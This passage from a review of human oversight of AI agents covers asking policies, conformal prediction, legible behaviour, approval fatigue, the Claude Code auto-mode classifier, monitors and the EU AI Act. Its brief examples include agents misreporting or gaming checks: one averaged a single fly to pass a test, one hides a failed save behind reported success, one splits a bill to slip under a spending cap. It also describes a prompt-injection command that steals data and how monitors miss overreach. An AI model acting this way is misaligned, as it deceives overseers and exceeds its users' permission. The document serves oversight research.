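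Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule to individual tool calls. A search that the agent can repeat and a transfer that it cannot reverse may each have a 20% chance of error. In their simulation, 14.75% of runs contained a harmful error when the system chose which actions to check by uncertainty alone. This fell to 7.02%, with the same amount of computing, when the system also considered each action's consequences, its reversibility and the resources needed to check it. But Zhang and colleagues assume that human approval removes 96% of errors, a rate that experiments on complacency give little reason to expect.

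Approval fatigue may also lower the fix rate as the agent asks more. If an agent interrupts whenever p exceeds 2% and this drops the fix rate to 5%, the right threshold becomes 20%, and most of those interruptions were mistakes. The rule is sound for one question, but a designer who applies it to thousands has to account for their effect on the person answering. One option is to limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget and penalizes questions more heavily when their answers are unlikely to be useful. Telling the agent about the user's situation may help too. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, *LHAW* (2026) found that the agent gained more from each question when its instructions described the user's time as more valuable.

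When several agents rely on the same person, the downside of asking a question also depends on which other agents are waiting. In an example from Wang, Liu and Wang, two programming agents need the same person at the same moment, one to ask which time zone defines a business day and the other to ask whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no ranking calculated one agent at a time is optimal, so agents that each follow the asking rule separately won't generally put their questions in the best order. In synthetic tests, their coordinated policy cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules, though the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

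### Choosing when to ask by conformal prediction

The asking rule needs a good estimate of p. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can work with poor estimates, provided the developer has enough labeled examples of the situations the agent will face. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot proceeds as follows:

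1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The system records the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the right answer.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the cutoff is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model gave that option 0.95, the robot would go ahead without asking.

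To set the cutoff, Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios and labeled the correct step in each. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct step, so a high score means the model did badly. For a target of 85%, q̂ is the 341st-lowest score, because 85% of 401 is 341 when rounded up. The system keeps the options with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

If a new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of being no higher than q̂, in which case the correct step is in the set. For an allowed failure rate ε, the coverage guarantee is

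P(correct step is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cutoff so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds for the particular set of examples they collected.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model that is often confidently wrong gives low probabilities to correct steps in the examples, which lowers the cutoff, so the sets get larger and the robot asks for help more often. On kitchen tasks, plans were correct 87% of the time with both GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2L, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with PaLM-2L.

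For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. When a robot sorted food according to a simulated person's preferences, asking for help raised task success from 38% to 74%, close to the 75% target. But the robot asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, too often to count as signaling by exception.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of questions by training the planner so that fewer wrong actions reach the cutoff. On simple grid-world tasks with a 95% target, the share of steps that needed help fell from 12.7% to 9.7%, and about half of the missions finished without a question.

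*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) extends the method to agents that search for documents and use tools. A final answer can look fine even though the agent relied on the wrong document, so the system scores the risk of every step and combines the scores. If each of 20 steps has a risk of 2%, the combined score is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The system accepts a run if its score is within a limit set from past runs. Otherwise, the agent searches again, abstains or calls a person. With 99 past runs and a 5% target, the limit may let through at most four failures among those runs, because the calculation adds one imaginary failed run as a precaution and (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) is 5%.

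### When the guarantee fails

Conformal prediction requires new cases to come from the same source as the examples. Opoku and Banahene try to handle changes in tools and documents by giving more weight to similar past runs, but treat the limit as fragile when too few similar runs remain. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the person must also answer correctly, the text given to the model must describe the scene accurately, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. If an operator absentmindedly picks the metal bowl, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the robot asked the right question.

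The guarantee is also an average over all cases, including those in which a person helped. Suppose a robot asks for help in 60 of 100 tasks and acts alone in 40, with 15 failures allowed. All 15 could be among the 40, so the guarantee could hold even if more than a third of the actions it took without asking were wrong. An average can also hide dangerous errors among harmless ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the text of an email and its recipient carry very different risks, and sets a separate threshold for each type of field.

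The guarantee can fail without outward signs. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models on questions the models answered alone, then showed them messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The questions had not changed, but the set of candidate answers included the correct one only 74% of the time, down from 90%. Hu and Su also tested a policy that acts when only one answer remains in the set and otherwise calls a person. When the messages turned a right answer into a wrong one, the policy acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time with four models combined and 71% of the time with the largest single model they tested.

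### Relying on silence

If the second view is right, operators who respond to the agent's flags should catch more failures per minute of attention than operators who try to follow everything. The advantage should be largest when the agent tends to be unsure where it is wrong, and should disappear when it is confidently wrong. Developers can try to train agents to report their own faults. Experiments with confidence displays and false alarms provide evidence about how well people use such reports.

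The operator also has to decide how to interpret the absence of a flag. In the earlier example, an operator who checked only the 20 probable errors would miss half of the real errors, and one who checked all 116 flagged actions would still miss two. Nothing on the screen distinguishes those two from the other 882 unflagged actions. Checking a sample of the unflagged actions would help the operator estimate how many errors go unreported, but it uses some of the attention the flags were supposed to save.

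## The third view: make the behavior itself easy to read

An operator who cannot tell what an agent's silence means can still look at what the agent does. Supporters of the third view hold that an agent's actions, including their speed and order, are better evidence than its own account. An agent can give a sensible reason for a bad step or report 95% confidence in a wrong answer. But if it has run the same failing command nine times, an operator can see that it is in trouble even if the agent hasn't recognized it. Designers can make such signs easier to see and arrange the work so that the agent's first steps do little harm if they are wrong.

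### The autopilot that hid a fault

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that poor feedback was the real problem in accidents that critics blamed on too much automation. Automatic equipment did the routine work well but gave the crew little sign of what it was doing, so they were unprepared when it reached its limits. In one of Norman's examples, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in 1985. The uneven thrust pulled the plane to the right, and the autopilot compensated until it could do no more. The plane then rolled over and fell about 31,500 feet before the captain regained control.

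The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) supports Norman's main point but not every detail. Norman counts this among the cases in which the crew did not know a problem was developing. In fact, the captain saw that the engine was not responding, and the flight engineer told him it had flamed out. What they missed was how hard the autopilot was working to keep the plane level. It did so by turning the control wheel to the left, and the flight recorder captured the angle:

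| Time | Control wheel | State of the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | Almost level |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | Almost level, losing speed |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | Almost level, still losing speed |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | Banked 23° to the right and descending |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left; captain disengages the autopilot | Banked 64° to the right |

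The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. For the first few minutes, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level looked nearly normal, and apart from the airspeed, only the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. He did not have his hands on the wheel or check it regularly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. The crew had more than three minutes to act. The captain's training called for him to disengage the autopilot and correct with the rudder, which the autopilot could not use. Norman blames the design, but the two explanations are compatible. The captain neglected his instruments, and the autopilot's corrections made the neglect look harmless until the autopilot could no longer compensate.

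Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer. The first officer would probably have remarked that the plane needed more and more correction, even without knowing why. Something similar happened on another flight, where a fuel leak was slowly unbalancing the plane and the autopilot was correcting for it. The second officer mentioned a fuel gauge reading he couldn't explain. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was off center, and the crew found the leak.

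An automatic system may correct for a fault, but it should show how much it is correcting so that it doesn't mask a growing problem. Bainbridge wanted such systems to fail obviously, whereas Norman would let them keep working as long as they report how much they are correcting as well as the results. Later guidance for new autopilots, in *SE032*, calls for an alert when the aircraft's response differs significantly from the commands the autopilot has received. Such an alert is useful but can come late. On the China Airlines flight, the wheel had reached about 20° some 48 seconds before the plane began to bank to the right.

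The same principle applies to software agents. Suppose an agent is copying 300 invoices into a spreadsheet, and whenever it can't find the total in the usual place, it estimates the total from the other figures. It does this for 2 of the first 100 invoices, 9 of the second 100 and 41 of the third. The progress bar moves steadily and the spreadsheet fills up. Perhaps no single estimate is doubtful enough to trigger a flag, but a running count of the estimates would show the operator that something about the invoices has changed. Developers can easily forget to include such a count because, as Norman observed of automatic equipment in general, the machine doesn't need the feedback to do its job.

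But operators may miss evidence that is in plain view. Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a flight simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the turned control wheel, even though he had read the accident report. Unusual behavior also stands out only if normal behavior looks different. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing approach. The first officer didn't realize it, partly because this captain hardly ever answered callouts and often flew low. Likewise, if an agent retries commands dozens of times on every job, its operator can't use the retries to tell when a job is going badly.

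Norman wanted feedback that was "informative, yet nonintrusive", like the chatter of an experienced crew, rather than an alarm for each of these signs, because crews already had too many alarms. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to build it. A programmer could easily write a check for excessive steering or a fuel leak, but could not write one for a problem nobody had anticipated.

### Predictable and legible motion

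Roboticists have a more exact account of what makes behavior readable. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early. An operator trying to catch a misunderstanding needs legible behavior, because they can't assume the agent is pursuing the goal they had in mind.

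If a robot arm starts midway between two cups and reaches for the one on the right, the most predictable path is a straight line, since it wastes no effort. But if the cups are close together, a straight reach for one looks much like a straight reach for the other. A more legible reach swings out to the right first. It is longer and a little odd, but it would make no sense as a way to get the left cup.

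The model assumes that observers expect efficient motion. For each possible goal G, they judge how wasteful the motion so far would be if G were the goal:

waste(G) = cost so far + cheapest way to finish at G − cheapest way from the start to G

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−waste(G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. If both cups seemed equally likely, and the motion would be 1.4 units more wasteful for reaching the left cup than the right, the probability that the robot is reaching for the right cup is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%.

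The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal over the course of the motion, with earlier moments weighted more. If the motion lasts T seconds, the weight at time t is T − t:

legibility = Σ (T − t) × P(true goal | motion up to t) / Σ (T − t)

Suppose each reach takes 4 seconds and we check the observer's beliefs after each of the first three. The probabilities are invented:

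| Time | Weight | Straight reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 55% | 80% |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 65% | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 90% | 95% |
| Legibility score | | 64% | 86% |

For the straight reach, the score is (3 × 55 + 2 × 65 + 1 × 90) / 6, or about 64%. Suppose the observer wanted the left cup and will object once they are 80% sure that the robot is going for the right cup. With the curved reach, they can object after 1 second, with 3 seconds left. With the straight reach, they are only 65% sure halfway through.

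Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how surprising a robot's motion could be and tested the results on novices. Exaggerating the motion made the robot's goal easier to read within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people grew less confident that they knew what the robot was trying to do. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, also provides some evidence that legible motion makes physical collaboration with a robot more fluent.

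A software agent can make its intent easier to read by choosing which step to take first. If the agent buying museum tickets for "next Friday" compares sellers first and picks the date last, the operator can't tell which Friday it will choose until just before payment. Opening the calendar first would reveal a misunderstanding right away. However, this more legible order may be less predictable, because many people would look for a seller first.

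The score has two limits as a guide for supervising agents. It measures how early a watching person can infer the goal, so it is little help to an operator who comes back an hour later. It also covers only the goal, so it can't reveal that an agent pursuing the right goal has misread 84 euros as 48.

Actions can mislead as well as words. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the same mathematics to deception. This makes sense because a planner that can raise an observer's confidence in the true goal can also lower it. Behavior is harder to fake than a statement only when faking it takes a lot of effort, and a robot can easily make a small detour toward the wrong cup.

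### Showing what the agent could not do

When a robot fails, it often just stops, and a person watching may not know what it was attempting or what went wrong. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed motions that show both. For example, when a robot grips a cup that is too heavy to lift, its hand can't rise, so it raises and lowers its elbow three times instead, which looks like someone straining to lift the cup.

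To generate such a motion, the system keeps the hand where it got stuck and searches for the motion most similar to a successful attempt. The obvious ways to measure similarity can produce confusing results. For example, when the system copied how the arm's joints would have moved in a real lift, the elbow went down. It worked better to make the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the path the hand would have taken.

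Speed also affected how clear the motion was. Kwon and colleagues showed 60 people the same motions with fast, moderate and slow attempts, each followed by a return at moderate speed. The fast attempt was the clearest, and 58% ranked it first. Its speed may have made it look like the purposeful part of the motion, where the robot was spending effort.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting the cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new motions, and half saw the robot repeat the failed action, the standard method. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of the first group put the right one first, compared with 60% of the second. The first group also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five candidates. The gains were largest for pushing tasks, where it is hard to tell what a robot is trying to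 do if it only touches a shelf.

The method covers only failures in which the hand cannot move any further, and the robot must already know that it has failed. It therefore makes visible failures easier to diagnose but does nothing for silent ones. A software agent can do the same by showing its failed attempt. If it can't save a file to a shared folder, it can show the folder, the file and the refusal, so the operator can see what it was trying to do and what stopped it. An agent that quietly saves the file elsewhere and reports success hides both.

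### Finding the moments that matter

No one can watch everything an agent does, but in most situations its exact choice makes little difference. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people how a system acts in its "critical states", the situations in which it considers the choice of action very important. A state counts as critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

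value of best action − average value of all actions > threshold

For example, a self-driving car on an empty road might assign a value of 10 to keeping its speed, 9 to slowing down, 9 to moving left and 8 to moving right. The average is 9, so the gap between the highest value and the average is only 1. If the car in front brakes hard, the values might be 0, 10, 2 and 0. The average is now 3 and the gap is 7, so with a threshold of 5, only the second situation is critical.

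These values are the system's estimates, so the list of critical states shows what the system has and hasn't learned. If the list includes red lights and pedestrians at crosswalks but no pedestrians elsewhere, the passenger should be ready to take over when someone steps into the road. A passenger who sees an empty crosswalk on the list may prefer another car.

Huang and colleagues tested this with two driving programs that crashed about equally often in a simulator, although one failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Each of sixty people saw either ten critical states from each program, a one-minute recording of each, or each program's behavior in random states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse program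 than from the better one. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either program. Their trust ratings were higher for the better program, but not significantly so.

In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, people trusted a program much less after seeing it do the wrong thing in a critical state, but their ratings hardly changed when a critical state was missing from the list. People can notice an omission only if they know the task well enough to say what should have been there. This is a weakness because an omission is the more worrying error. Nothing prompts a program to act with special care in a state it hasn't identified as critical.

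### Pacing for software agents

Pacing is how fast an agent acts, how it orders reversible and irreversible steps, and where it pauses. Good pacing can give the operator more time to intervene, even if they notice an error no sooner.

Operators have more time to catch a mistake if the agent does its reversible steps first. Suppose an agent must calculate new prices for 300 customers and email each of them. A price takes 2 seconds to calculate and an email takes 1 second to send. If the agent handles the customers one at a time, an operator who looks in at minute 10 and finds that the formula is wrong is too late for 200 of them. If the agent calculates all the prices before it sends any emails, the same operator can still stop all 300 emails, and the full job takes 15 minutes either way.

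**Pauses before commitment.** The agent in this example should stop at minute 10 and show the prices before it sends anything. It could then send five emails and wait a little before sending the rest, in case a customer replies that the price is wrong. Huang and colleagues' definition suggests pausing where the choice of action makes the most difference. But the agent will not pause at a step whose importance it has missed, so developers also need a fixed list of actions that always require a pause, like the one in Magentic-UI. A pause gives the operator time to check, but experiments are needed to find out whether people use that time well.

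An agent with a question can often wait to ask it until the operator reaches a natural break, such as the end of a paragraph or a phone call, much as LookOut waited for users to finish reading. It can also finish its current part of the job, so that the operator has something complete to judge. Waiting is safe only while the agent's steps are reversible, which is another reason to do the reversible ones first. If the agent has already begun sending emails and suspects an error, it should stop and interrupt immediately.

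**Small, reviewable changes.** Suppose a programming agent changes 4 lines to fix a bug and also reformats the file, which changes another 400. A reviewer who receives everything at once must find the 4 lines that matter. If the agent submits the fix separately, the reviewer can read those lines closely and undo them without losing the reformatting. Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to follow. However, an operator who sees only small pieces may miss what they add up to, so the operator also needs a summary of the whole. For example, when an agent splits a hotel bill into two claims to get under a spending cap, each claim looks fine on its own.

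### What it costs

Legible behavior is usually slower. The curved reach is longer than the straight one, and an agent that pauses must wait for someone to respond. Suppose a job takes an agent 40 minutes, and its operator checks for messages every 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes for each review. Each pause adds an average of 7 minutes, so the job takes 68 minutes with four pauses and 47 with a single pause before the irreversible step. The agent can recover some of this time by doing other reversible work while it waits.

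Slowing the agent down throughout is a cruder remedy. If the same job involves 240 actions, a 10-second delay after each one doubles the total time. The delay gives the operator more time to intervene, but it may also lead them to stop watching, since most participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't want to watch a slow agent. It is probably better to let an agent work quickly where its steps are easy to undo and use the time saved for a few pauses.

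For some jobs, even one pause is too long. An agent that defends a network may have to cut off an intruder within seconds, and if it waits for approval, the intruder may finish copying the data. The agent's operator can study its behavior afterward, but has to decide beforehand what it may do on its own.

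## The fourth view: do not let safety depend on a person noticing

Supporters of the fourth view would decide in advance what an agent may do wherever a mistake could cause serious harm, not just in emergencies such as a network attack. Displays, flags and good pacing make trouble easier to notice, but operators still have to look, understand what they see and act. Research on vigilance and complacency suggests that they often won't.

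An automated check examines an action before it runs, and applies the same test to the thousandth action as to the first. It can stop the action without waiting for an operator to notice or diagnose the problem. Limits on access make some errors harmless even if nobody detects them. For example, an agent without the password to a customer database can't delete it. Making actions reversible gives people more time to intervene, so a user who can restore yesterday's files can still fix a mistake they discover today.

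### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. How users avoid the prompts is more revealing. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

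*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, for example, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

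Careful people also approve actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 surveyed developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who knew of none. These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and they don't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but they give little reason to expect that warnings will lead to closer review.

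Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions when to stop asking for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. A system that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would stop asking even when the user was no longer tired.

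### An automated approver

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. It works as follows:

1. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without a check, because these actions either change nothing or leave a record that the user can review.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a quick check that errs toward blocking.
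3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision back to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Supporters of transparency, by contrast, want operators to see an agent's explanations.

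The quick check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, and the longer review reduced this to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

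Developers can also correct an automated check for everyone at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. In a test on attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

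### People against the classifier

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study comparing auto mode with human review. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

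The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the totals and the cases in which the two disagreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused only 6, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous to both. Adding these testers as a second layer would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

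The human refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two human rates come from different people. The drop is good evidence of fatigue only if the people who reached 50 prompts were otherwise similar to the rest.

One reason to be careful with these results is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it work for longer. Another is that the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Someone who approves the deletion of a folder in a test environment may assume that the organizers have made it safe. Real developers might therefore refuse more often, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Low stakes also don't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the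 start.

The published results don't include the testers' false-alarm rate either. A tester who also refused 13.6% of safe commands would have a sensitivity (d′) of zero. If testers refused 3% of safe commands, which is roughly how often real users refuse any command, their d′ would be about 0.8. Combining auto mode's 89% with the 0.4% false-alarm rate from the earlier test gives a d′ of about 3.9. These figures are rough because the inputs come from different tests, but the gap is large.

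The experiment also measured how people respond to ordinary prompts, not how well they can review an action when they try. Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Responding in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests don't make people safe but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on routine prompts but much weaker evidence against human review in general.

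### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, such as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. The agent did serious harm without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

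These sessions involved real work, but the comparison depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and six in each do serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, the systems also flagged sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous attempt.

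People also choose a mode to suit the job. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, there are more chances to do serious harm in manual sessions than in auto mode. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but randomly assigning users to modes would be a much better test.

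### Monitors and limits on access

A check on individual actions can miss a failure that develops over many steps. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitors that follow an agent's behavior as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or call a person. It argues that because agents act directly on the world, a person who reviews the result afterward may be too late.

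How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes, whether anyone can undo its actions, and what its design allows it to do. An agent that drafts a résumé with fixed tools needs little monitoring, but one that transfers money and chooses its own tools needs much more. Partnership on AI recommends layering controls before actions, during them and across steps, because no single control catches everything. It also acknowledges that monitoring may cost about as much as the agent itself, and that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

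*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests a monitor that learns only from healthy runs and takes only microseconds per step. Over 2,823 runs, it caught 71% of failures with a false-alarm limit of 5%. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, those rates would produce 71 real alerts, 45 false ones and 29 missed failures. An automatic response can deal with some of the alerts, but if a person has to investigate all 116, the system again depends on human attention.

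In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) warn that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes uses.

Willison would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a command that looks like a normal file download but steals all the data the agent can reach. A classifier might not flag the command, but the command can't steal private data if the agent has no access to it.

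Srikumar and Nguyen reply that limits work only for failures that designers can predict, and that monitoring is for the rest. This seems only partly right. Withholding a user's payment details prevents an agent from spending the user's money for any reason, including ones nobody predicted. But limits can't prevent an agent from misusing access it needs for its job. For example, an agent that has to send emails can send the wrong one.

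Users may also struggle to write good limits. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either automated review or approving each action. Safe default limits therefore matter, because many users won't write better ones.

### What an automated check can miss

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) agree that adding a person to the loop doesn't make an agent safe. But they argue people will always be necessary, because agents can go wrong whenever they turn a goal into a plan or a plan into actions. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology lab that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks.

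In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group. Its answer passed the test because the numbers were within the permitted range. When the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, one whose speed happened to be close to the average. The lab can now write an automated check for this shortcut, but a person had to discover it first.

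In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher checks that the left and right legs alternate, as they should in a walking fly, but they can still appear to alternate after the shift. Even an expert could miss silent failures like these two.

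Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent, can see what it is doing, and have enough control over it. Developers often add approval prompts and pause buttons without doing enough to help people understand the agent or see what it is doing, partly because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's actions. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question. A user who is officially responsible for such a system may take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

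They want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. Organizations that use agents should give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and should make sure they can get the records needed to investigate failures.

### Can better design restore human oversight?

Passi is also one of the authors of the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that the design of current agents has weakened human oversight and that better design could support it again. On this view, Anthropic's experiment tells us as much about permission prompts as about people. Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software:

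- Operators record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them.
- At high-stakes moments, the system asks a question such as what assumption the approval rests on.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the changes together, while automated checks handle anything that doesn't require judgment.

They also want employers to have overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and to choose overseers who don't benefit from approving the AI's work. Employers would drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny and watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. An overseer who missed a planted error could take a break, move to other work or retrain.

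One objection is that better-aligned agents will make all this unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such agents depend on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that developers often train agents on human approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training may make the agent's output easier to approve without making it better.

They acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They draw their proposals from several fields but do not test them together on people supervising agents. Some of the proposals, such as automated checks and scheduled breaks, also fit the fourth view because they don't depend on an overseer noticing that something is wrong. The remaining disagreement is about how much attention good design can restore. Repeating the 1,053-tester experiment with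 grouped changes and plain descriptions of their effects would help settle it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the organization that uses it.

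The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

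The article partly fits the fourth view, because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other safeguards. Its weakest provision may be the requirement that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce.

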